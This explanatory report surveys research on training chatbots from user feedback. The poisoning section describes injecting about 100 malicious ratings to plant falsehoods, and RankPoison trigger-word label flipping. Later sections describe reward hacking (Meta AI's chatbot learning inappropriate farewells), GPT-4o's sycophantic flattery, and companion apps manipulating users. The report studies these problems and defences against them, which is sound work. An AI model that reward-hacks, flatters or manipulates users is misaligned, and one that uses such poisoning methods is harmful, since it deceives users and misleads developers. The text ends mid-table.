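In the financial news experiment, the model chose the falsehood 73% of the time when 100 malicious ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share of the data. By contrast, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes RLHF as relatively robust, since attackers have to corrupt at least 5% of the data.

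For a provider with a million ratings, 5% would be 50,000 ratings, far more than the 100 that one person could easily supply. But the 73% comes from a two-option question that the model already got wrong a third of the time, and nobody has shown that 100 ratings would have the same effect among a million.

Earlier attacks usually assumed more access. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, in which a malicious rater reverses some preference labels to make the model write unusually long answers when a prompt begins with a trigger word. A company can screen and supervise the raters it pays but has much less control over who uses its chatbot.

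### Defences

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* works only if the provider trains on users' ratings together with the conversations they came from, accepts many ratings about one subject from the same person, and does not check whether the approved answers are true. In the tests, the ratings trained the policy directly. If the provider first trains a reward model on many people's ratings, a falsehood has to change that model's scores before it can affect the chatbot, but *LLM Hypnosis* did not test this route.

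OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to train on a whole conversation when a user rates an answer, so some of these conditions are realistic. But that doesn't mean a rating goes straight into training. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate, and they say they have contacted major providers about the problem.

Filtering by a user's record should catch people who often disagree with everyone else. It may fail when the attacker picks a subject nobody else has rated, such as an invented animal, for much the same reason it failed against the trolls who labelled every unsafe message safe. A provider could also examine the prompts and discard ratings from conversations where the user steered the model towards a particular claim.

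Capping the number of ratings counted per user makes sense if the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share. With a cap of five, an attacker who needed 100 ratings would need 20 accounts, and the provider could look for accounts that behave alike. But a cap also discards honest feedback from the most active users. Neither Ju and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues tested a cap, so it is unclear how low it would have to be.

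Comparison with trusted data is probably the strongest of the three defences. Ju and colleagues trained their checking models on data that included the trolls' labels. A provider could instead use a model trained only on paid raters' labels, which trolls can't corrupt. That model would still miss falsehoods that the raters would also believe, so the provider would need to check factual claims against reliable sources. It could also compare the old and retrained models' answers on the subjects covered by users' ratings, since a general test is unlikely to include them.

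As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack through ratings on a deployed commercial chatbot. The known cases of manipulation used other methods. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group posted false stories that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and that DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries repeated the claim for a while. The posts probably reached the summaries as search results, which would require no retraining or votes. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes wider efforts to plant bad data on the web, and notes that AI companies filter their training data, which makes commercial models considerably harder to corrupt.

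The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A provider that found such an attack in its ratings would have little reason to publicise it, and a user who received the false answer would probably assume it was an ordinary chatbot mistake.

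## Heart reactions as a reward at Meta AI

The developers of BlenderBot 3x worried mostly about hostile users, but Meta's researchers ran into a different problem when they trained the company's main chatbot, Meta AI, on praise that was probably sincere. In 2025 they described the method, which they called reinforcement learning from user feedback. Users could react to a message with a heart, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They then used its predictions as part of the reward when training new versions of the chatbot.

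The judges were ordinary users, who saw one answer at a time and had no guidelines. They gave a heart to about one message in a thousand, whereas visitors to the BlenderBot website had reacted to about one in 25.

### Why hearts instead of thumbs

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated more strongly with retention, or how often users come back to the product. But people who already enjoy Meta AI may both give more hearts and return more often, in which case a model that gets more hearts from them wouldn't improve retention.

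Hearts are rare, but each one is attached to a particular message, so a model can learn from them more easily than from retention. One reply among many seldom decides whether someone opens an app next week. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train on retention at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. A model predicted the chance of a return visit after each of several candidate replies, and the predictions hardly differed. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return raised expected retention by 0.78 percentage points. Choosing them by a mix of 26 predicted behaviours, such as agreeing with the chatbot or reporting an insight, raised it by 1.54 points.

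### Predicting a heart

The researchers trained their reward model, P[Love], on a million conversations, of which 100,000 included a heart. At the live rate, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages, so hearts were far more common in the training data than in ordinary use. For each message, the model predicts the probability p of a heart. The loss is −log p if the user gave a heart and −log(1 − p) if not, so a prediction of 10% gives a loss of 2.30 when there is a heart and 0.11 when there isn't. A message without a heart is a negative example even if the user never gives hearts.

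This loss needs no preference pairs. To test how training without pairs affects accuracy, the researchers took Anthropic's published helpfulness pairs and kept one answer from each at random, labelled 1 if raters had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than one trained on full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

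That result is more reassuring about the loss function than about hearts. Anthropic's raters judged every pair, whereas users choose when to react, and the experiment did not simulate that choice.

The researchers tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in its training data. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher 85% of the time. As a precaution against reward hacking, the researchers had made sure beforehand that its scores were only weakly correlated with message length (0.10).

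### Mixing three rewards

The new reward joined two existing ones, for helpfulness and safety:

total reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × predicted heart

The researchers trained a baseline version with w = 0, a moderate one with w = 0.1 and an aggressive one with w = 0.3. They adapted a framework that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues had developed at Meta and described in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). One version of that framework adds a first step to rejection sampling, in which automatic judges discard any answer that breaks a rule.

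A small change in w can change which answer scores highest. Suppose the chatbot can reply to an unclear message with either a follow-up question or a warm farewell. Both are equally safe, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted heart | Total at w = 0 | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
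| Warm farewell | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The totals leave out safety, which adds the same amount to both. The question has the higher total until w reaches about 0.23, when the farewell overtakes it. The gaps differ from prompt to prompt, so the chatbot's behaviour changes more gradually across a set of prompts.

The real weights don't show how much each reward mattered, which also depends on how widely its scores vary. In the aggressive version, the average heart score rose by 0.007 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.25. If the formula had used raw scores, the gain would have added 0.002 to the combined reward and the loss would have subtracted 0.175, so training would have been unlikely to produce this change. The researchers presumably rescaled the scores first, as Xu, Helenowski and colleagues do by converting each score into the estimated chance that the answer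 beats a reference answer to the same prompt.

### The live test

The researchers compared each new version with the baseline in A/B tests on real users. They measured helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Baseline (w = 0) | Moderate (w = 0.1) | Aggressive (w = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
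| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The 28% increase took hearts from 0.100% to 0.128% of messages, or about one extra heart per 3,600 messages.

Only the gaps between reward scores are meaningful, so the 4% and 16% drops in helpfulness that the researchers report mean little. If the scores follow the usual Bradley–Terry scale, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. So the aggressive version was noticeably less helpful, but not drastically.

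With a million prompts for each version, even very rare clicks can give a clear result. The 95% confidence interval for the aggressive version is a rise of 19% to 37%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For the moderate version, it is a rise of just under 1% to 19%.

These intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user sends many prompts, and some users give hearts far more freely than others. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of only 0.02 between the same user's reactions would make the 9.7% rise statistically insignificant. The 28% rise would remain significant under almost any such correlation.

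*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes another problem, which a larger sample can't fix. A chatbot's answers influence what people ask next, so the two versions in an A/B test soon receive different prompts. Li imagines two email assistants that both succeed at 90% of routine requests. The better one writes such good emails that users start asking it for delicate ones, which are harder. In the second round it succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the other, although it is at least as good at both kinds of email. A chatbot can also raise its average by steering people towards conversations in which it already does well.

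Li therefore recommends measuring each important type of request separately. Meta's researchers did this by use, and found that hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, which were also the uses most associated with hearts in the training data. A million prompts are enough to show that the aggressive version received more hearts, and roughly in which uses, but not that its users were better off.

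### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

Users often give a heart to say goodbye. After a user thanks the chatbot for its help, it wishes them a good day, and they tap the heart on that last message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

Farewells and hearts occur together because both tend to come at the end of a conversation. P[Love] was trained only to predict hearts, so it could treat a farewell as a sign of a heart, and it gave farewells high scores even where they made no sense. For example, when a user greeted the chatbot in the middle of a conversation, P[Love] favoured a reply that said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day.

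Training on these scores made farewells more common. The share of messages containing "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version and almost quadrupled in the aggressive one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which fits the same pattern, since a question invites the user to continue.

The aggressive version said goodbye even when users typed gibberish or just "ok", and said it again when they wrote back. The researchers saw this most often when a prompt was unclear or contained no real instruction. A follow-up question would have been useful in those cases.

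The researchers recorded no visible reward hacking in the moderate version because they didn't find it repeating itself in this way. That seems generous, since the moderate version had the same bias towards ending conversations, only too weak for anyone to notice in a sample of chats.

The goodbyes probably weren't the main source of the extra hearts, although they were the most obvious symptom. Even if adding "bye" to a message doubled its chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The researchers think the change in tone mattered most. The chatbot had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated its answers as more positive. Their average length had barely changed, so the precaution against length had worked, but the researchers had taken no precaution against farewells.

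The researchers counted hearts per message, so the chatbot could also raise its rate by ending conversations early, without earning any more hearts. If a user gives one heart in a conversation with ten replies, the rate is 10%. If the chatbot ends the conversation after eight replies and the user still gives one heart, the rate is 12.5%. Hearts per user would be a better measure here.

P[Love] also penalised refusals, which may help explain why unsafe answers became slightly more common. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, although users did give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

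### Why a good predictor made a bad target

P[Love] was very good at comparing versions of the chatbot. The researchers had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 real prompts and averaged each version's P[Love] scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that the versions had produced in live A/B tests. Ten versions is a small sample, and the usual 95% interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make P[Love] useful for screening new versions before users see them.

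The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well after the researchers had trained models against it. Its scores implied that hearts would rise by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one. The actual rises were 9.7% and 28%, so it overestimated both but ranked the versions correctly.

This differs from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because users did give Meta's chatbot more hearts. But hearts became a weaker sign of good answers. Predicting hearts more accurately would not fix that, and might make the goodbyes worse.

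The problem was hard to foresee from the ten earlier versions because hearts can reflect quality among models that differ in ordinary ways. If some versions are more helpful than others, their users will be more satisfied and will probably give more hearts. But training on hearts reinforces any change that earns more of them, including behavior absent from the earlier versions, such as saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello.

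*Correlated Proxies* (2024) formalises this idea. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward for the behaviour of some starting policy, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. If the true reward is the helpfulness score, both of Meta's new versions were reward hacking, since both scored below the baseline, but if Meta only wanted hearts, neither was. The definition doesn't specify which of these a developer ought to want.

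*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is almost impossible to find a reward signal that can't be hacked. In the paper, a proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. When a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards that rank policies differently meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a model can't learn anything from a constant reward. This is because a policy's average reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action. Unless hearts rank policies exactly as helpfulness does, some change in how often the model takes each action, such as asking fewer questions and saying more farewells, will raise one average and lower the other.

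This result concerns what could happen if a policy were free to change in any way. In practice, much depends on how and how hard the developer optimises. When Zhu and colleagues used the same mix of 26 behaviours to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies, predicted retention rose and they found no serious side effects. When they trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words, with little useful added, and the simulated users reported fewer insights and disengaged more. Reinforcement learning can push the model towards new replies, while picking is limited to those it already writes.

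Meta seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a team there later found that thumbs-ups also cluster at the ends of conversations, and it used its models of user signals only to rank candidate answers, not directly as a reinforcement-learning reward.

### Rewarding hearts only for helpful answers

The researchers first tried several weights and avoided the highest. This limits the damage but gives up most of the gain in hearts, and the model trained with a moderate weight still asked far fewer questions. In a weighted sum, enough predicted hearts can always make up for a less helpful answer.

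They therefore proposed, as future work, to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A developer might require a helpfulness score of at least 0.75. The farewell in the example with the unclear message scores 0.60, so it would get no reward for hearts, however large w was. After a user has said goodnight, a farewell might score 0.85 and get the full reward, so the chatbot could still learn to say goodbye warmly, but only when the user was leaving.

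Xu, Helenowski and colleagues provide some evidence that conditions of this kind work. They trained a model on several tasks at once, including one that rewarded predicted likes from users. With ordinary PPO and a single combined reward, the share of simple programming problems the model solved without worked examples fell from 51% to 0.2%. With judges that rejected faulty code and other unacceptable answers, that share rose to 63%, and the model scored as high on predicted likes as it did with PPO. When the researchers removed the judges and changed nothing else, performance on these problems again fell sharply after about 180 training steps. Because the likes were only predicted, the experiment doesn't show how real users would have reacted.

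Helpfulness can't be tested by running a program, as code can, so Meta would have to rely on another reward model. The policy might then learn to score just above the threshold without being much more helpful. If the threshold is too low, answers with needless farewells will pass. If it is too high, few answers will qualify, and hearts will hardly influence the training.

The helpfulness score fell as the goodbyes spread, so requiring a minimum score would probably prevent many of them. It would do less to prevent cheerful but wrong answers, because a helpfulness model trained on raters' preferences can miss the same errors the raters did.

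## Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta also lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Each character has a name, traits and instructions, and people mostly talk to it for entertainment or company. Meta's researchers repeatedly retrained the language model behind the characters on its conversations with users, and *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model. Seven came before the public launch on 29 July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

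Companies rarely publish such a record. The researchers are also unusually open about their aim, which was to raise engagement rather than to make the model a better source of information.

### One cycle

Each cycle began with conversations between users and the current model. The researchers removed near-duplicates and conversations that failed privacy and safety filters, then balanced the rest by language, region and purpose. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% had to be the openings of conversations. The researchers also added conversations that contractors and Meta's specialists had held with the model.

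Raters then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging one. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. In a separate task, they mildly provoked a character to see whether it would drop its assigned personality. The researchers filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score replies by those features.

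These raters had to guess what other people would find engaging, and they often disagreed. In one experiment, three raters judged each pair. A reward model matched one randomly chosen rater 59% of the time before training on these judgements and 59% to 60% afterwards. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%. So one judgement per pair was good enough for training, but too noisy for checking whether the reward model had improved.

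The researchers trained reward models on the raters' choices, and smaller models to predict how users would react. They then trained the chatbot, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. They used rejection sampling on recent conversations, then DPO to fix urgent faults in safety and style, and finally reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the raters' choices. An A/B test compared the new version with the current one for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic for each. Conversations with the released version supplied data for the next cycle.

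This resembles the remedy that Gao and colleagues derived but did not test, in which a developer optimises in short stages and collects fresh ratings before each one. Meta's reward models went out of date quickly. One was trained on ratings up to late September 2024 and tested on live chats from the next three batches, which ran to the end of December. It predicted raters' choices only 50% to 51% of the time. A model whose training data included the December batch got 67% of that batch right and did no worse on the older ones.

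### Breadth and depth of engagement

The researchers measured engagement in two ways:

breadth = average, over all users, of the share of periods in which the user was active

depth = total activity / number of users with any activity

If the periods are days, someone who chats on two days out of seven contributes 0.29 to the breadth average. The paper's appendix gives the number of messages a user sends as an example of activity. The researchers published only percentage changes in these measures, so outsiders can't tell how many extra messages a gain represents.

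Because depth leaves out inactive users, it can rise when a new version drives people away. Suppose 60 light users send 5 messages a week each and 40 heavy users send 50, for an average of 23. If half the light users leave and everyone else sends as many messages as before, the average rises to about 31. Breadth would fall, so one has to read the two measures together.

The table gives both measures for the launched versions, along with two win rates. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. The two win rates use different reward models, one trained on users' conversations and the other on internal ones.

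| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user-traffic reward model | Win rate, internal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
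| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The researchers report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. Seven versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, and only four (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains in both. The largest gain in breadth (8.8%) and the largest gain in depth (19.4%) came from different versions.

Some of the gains had little to do with learning from ratings. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version and accounted for nearly all of version 9's gain. In version 10, characters began sending pictures without being asked, which the researchers consider the main reason for that version's gain.

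Engagement rose substantially over the whole period, but the researchers acknowledge that the model updates did not cause all of the rise. The evidence for the effects of individual versions is stronger, because the A/B tests assigned users at random.

### What the chatbot got worse at

The researchers also ran ordinary benchmarks, mainly to check that the characters could still answer factual and practical questions. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored below the Llama 70B model it came from on all eight tests they compared, and far below it in harder mathematics and programming.

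| Benchmark | Llama 70B baseline | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

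On MATH and MBPP, version 7 even scored below the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which got 51.9 and 71.7.

Scores on MATH rose from 35.4 in version 2 to 58.7 in version 14 while the characters were also becoming more engaging, so gains in engagement don't seem to have steadily eroded other skills. The researchers mixed Llama's general training data into each version to protect such skills, which probably helped. Scores on MBPP, a test of Python programming, went up and down and ended well below the baseline. People chatting with a fictional character seldom need a Python program, so the A/B tests would hardly have registered this loss.

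The chatbots became much better at staying in character. When people mildly provoked them, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of conversations, the share was still about 16% in version 15.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12, released on 25 November 2024, was the biggest improvement so far according to the user-traffic reward model, which scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time. The internal reward model did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%).

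The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised. The replies suited the particular user conversations used to train the reward model, but users did not like them more.

The researchers also blamed heavy use of emojis and changed the raters' guidelines to reduce it. The main text describes a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, but the appendix reports a drop, from 20.2% of replies in version 10 to 15.9% in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12.

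Another reward model for user traffic, which read both replies together instead of scoring each separately, preferred version 12 in 66.8% of comparisons. It was almost as badly wrong despite its different design, and the warning came from the reward model trained on a different source of conversations. A developer who wants an independent check probably needs independent data more than a different design.

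After this failure, the researchers decided to keep reward models' win rates below 65% and to aim for about 60%. They treat the win rate as a rough measure of how far one cycle has moved the model. A smaller step gains less reward, but the next batch of ratings will then cover the kind of reply the model has begun to write. They also decided to treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning.

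The 65% limit doesn't fit the researchers' results very well. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and were among the most successful. Yet the researchers write that versions 13 to 15 all stayed within the limit, and elsewhere in the paper they give it as 70%. A strict 65% limit on both win rates would have blocked four versions (10, 11, 12 and 14), and all of them except version 12 significantly raised both breadth and depth.

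The difference between the win rates separates version 12 much more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other launched version. One failure is too little evidence to set a threshold for either measure, but for these versions, disagreement between the reward models was the better warning.

### Why predicted thumbs-ups made a poor reward

The researchers trained models to predict five user signals: a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the predictions of replies and thumbs-ups were reliable enough to use. Both ranked successive versions much as the raters' reward model did, but for four reasons the researchers decided not to use them as direct rewards.

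Users often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The model trained on these clicks therefore favoured long answers over questions, even though the question may have made the good answer possible.

Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes, as hearts did at Meta AI, so a chatbot trained to earn them could learn to flatter.

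The rate of thumbs-ups also varies with what people use the chatbot for. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of replies in romantic role-play and 1% in image generation. A model can then predict thumbs-ups fairly well just by recognising romantic role-play, without learning what makes a reply good.

Finally, the predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. Someone who was delighted with the last three replies will probably like the fourth, even if it is mediocre.

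Recognising the activity or the mood helps a model predict which messages in the logs got a thumbs-up, but it doesn't help a developer choose between replies. All the candidate replies to a message share the same conversation, so these clues raise or lower their scores together.

### What the prompts teach

Users also influenced the chatbot through the conversations that served as prompts. The researchers trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Five of the eight launched versions had smaller gains in depth.

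Each prompt contains part of a conversation, including the chatbot's earlier replies. Recent prompts are therefore closer to the conversations the new version will have to continue, but they also expose it to the previous version's habits. If version 10 uses many emojis, version 11 trains on conversations full of them.

To test whether a model picks up habits this way, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not favour a reply for containing them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of the earlier messages.

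That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. The reward model still scored the words, and if it gave cheerful ones higher scores, training would have made the chatbot more cheerful and perhaps more likely to use emojis too. Removing emojis from the prompts as well would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Characters also overused phrases such as "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", so the researchers wrote a program that removed many of these from the example answers and the prompts. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%.

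The choice of prompts can also shift training towards certain users. The researchers wanted to focus on prompts the chatbot handled badly, and at first looked for those with the lowest average reward. This method selected four times too many prompts from role-play and romance, because those conversations tend to be long and the reward model gave lower scores to replies in long conversations.

As with any Bradley–Terry reward, the scores are only meaningful for comparing answers to the same prompt. If three replies to one prompt score −3.1, −3.0 and −2.9, the average is low, but the chatbot can learn very little because the scores are so close. If they score −1, 0.5 and 2, some replies are much better than others, and training can make the better ones more common. The researchers therefore switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score.

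### Chai's earlier experiment

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, had already trained on engagement in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took their labels from what users did next, such as sending another message or pressing the button for a different reply, and used no raters. They trained a reward model to predict these actions, and the app generated four replies and showed the user the one with the highest score.

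Irvine and colleagues report that this made conversations up to 70% longer. They also tested three versions of the reward model over 30 days, comparing each with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
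| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one with the longest conversations brought back the fewest users. A developer who looked only at conversation length would have chosen it. Meta's tests measured activity within seven days, so heavy use of the characters in that period might also have been followed by less interest in them a month later.

Star ratings were much less useful to Chai. About 84% were the maximum, four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Training it to predict at least two stars instead lengthened them by 8.7%, probably because avoiding bad replies was more useful than telling good ones apart. The paper still has placeholders where some numbers should be, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

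The researchers at Chai planned next to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, a cycle they called a "fly-wheel". Meta did much the same on a larger scale, but gave raters' judgements priority over users' behaviour.

### What engagement leaves out

People may send more messages because they enjoy a conversation or because they find it hard to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a study of companion apps, including Chai, in which many apps answered users' farewells with emotional manipulation. Users stayed longer, and their activity after saying goodbye sometimes increased as much as 14-fold. If Meta's characters did this, depth would go up. There is no evidence that they do, but a reader could not tell from the engagement figures whether a rise came from manipulation or from better conversation.

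*CharacterFlywheel* lists well-being among the purposes of the product but reports no measure of it. The model wrongly refused harmless requests less often over time, but the paper gives no rate of unsafe replies, so readers can't tell whether the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers say that every released version had to pass automated safety tests and a review by people trying to provoke bad behaviour.

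As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published criticism of this project. The closest is a general criticism of training on short-term preferences by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, the model that Meta's characters are based on, and added an adjustable pattern to its internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with these versions every weekday for four weeks.

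People found the warm versions more engaging but no more helpful. The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. People who used warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used cold versions.

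This is a good reason to doubt that a seven-day test shows what users will want later. In the trial, the warm versions' advantage averaged about 10 points over the first week, more than twice the advantage at the end. Meta's characters had also become warmer, and the share of positive replies rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. But many of Meta's users had probably talked to the characters before an A/B test began, so novelty may have mattered less. The trial also didn't use fictional characters or models trained for engagement.

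Evidence over a longer period is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a similar product, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up heavy or personal use reported slightly lower well-being, and the difference was mostly associated with spending less time with other people in person. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so loneliness may have led to chatbot use rather than the reverse. The people who answered it may also differ from the majority who didn't.

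Meta's paper gives no results by age, so it doesn't show how the chatbots affected teenagers. Tech Policy Press recounts a Reuters report that Meta's internal standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In January 2026, Meta announced in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta's platform had exposed children to sexual exploitation. These events don't show that training for engagement made the characters less safe for teenagers, but a rise in average engagement would not reveal whether it did.

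Meta could answer part of the welfare question with the A/B tests it already runs. It could keep some users on each version for several months, then ask both groups about loneliness, mood and time spent with friends. Kirk and colleagues could estimate effects on emotional health to within about 0.05 standard deviations with roughly 2,000 people, and Meta has millions of users.

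## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta learned from its A/B test of version 12 that its new characters were a disappointment. By contrast, users in OpenAI's A/B test liked an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, so OpenAI released it to everyone in April 2025. Within days, the company was withdrawing the update because it flattered people so much.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

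The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, to quickly reduce the worst of this behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

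### How an added reward can change the preferred answer

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of rewards. OpenAI says these rewards are meant to capture, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

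The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and trained it on newer data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the rewards or their weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the reward for predicted thumbs-ups, while an agreeable answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The total is the main reward plus w times the thumbs-up reward.

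| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The candid answer leads by 0.3 on the main reward and trails by 0.7 on thumbs, so the two answers tie when w, the weight on thumbs, is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Above that weight, training favours the agreeable answer, even though the candid one's lead on the main reward hasn't changed. If the two weights must add up to 1, the answers tie when the thumbs weight is 0.3.

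Changes that look safe separately can also cross this line together. Suppose OpenAI had set w at 0.3, and the change to memory had added another 0.1 to the agreeable answer's total, perhaps because the model now had information about what the user liked to hear. The last column gives the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, if the reference model gives each answer half the time.

| Changes made | Candid answer's lead | How often the policy agrees |
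|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| Memory only | 0.20 | 12% |
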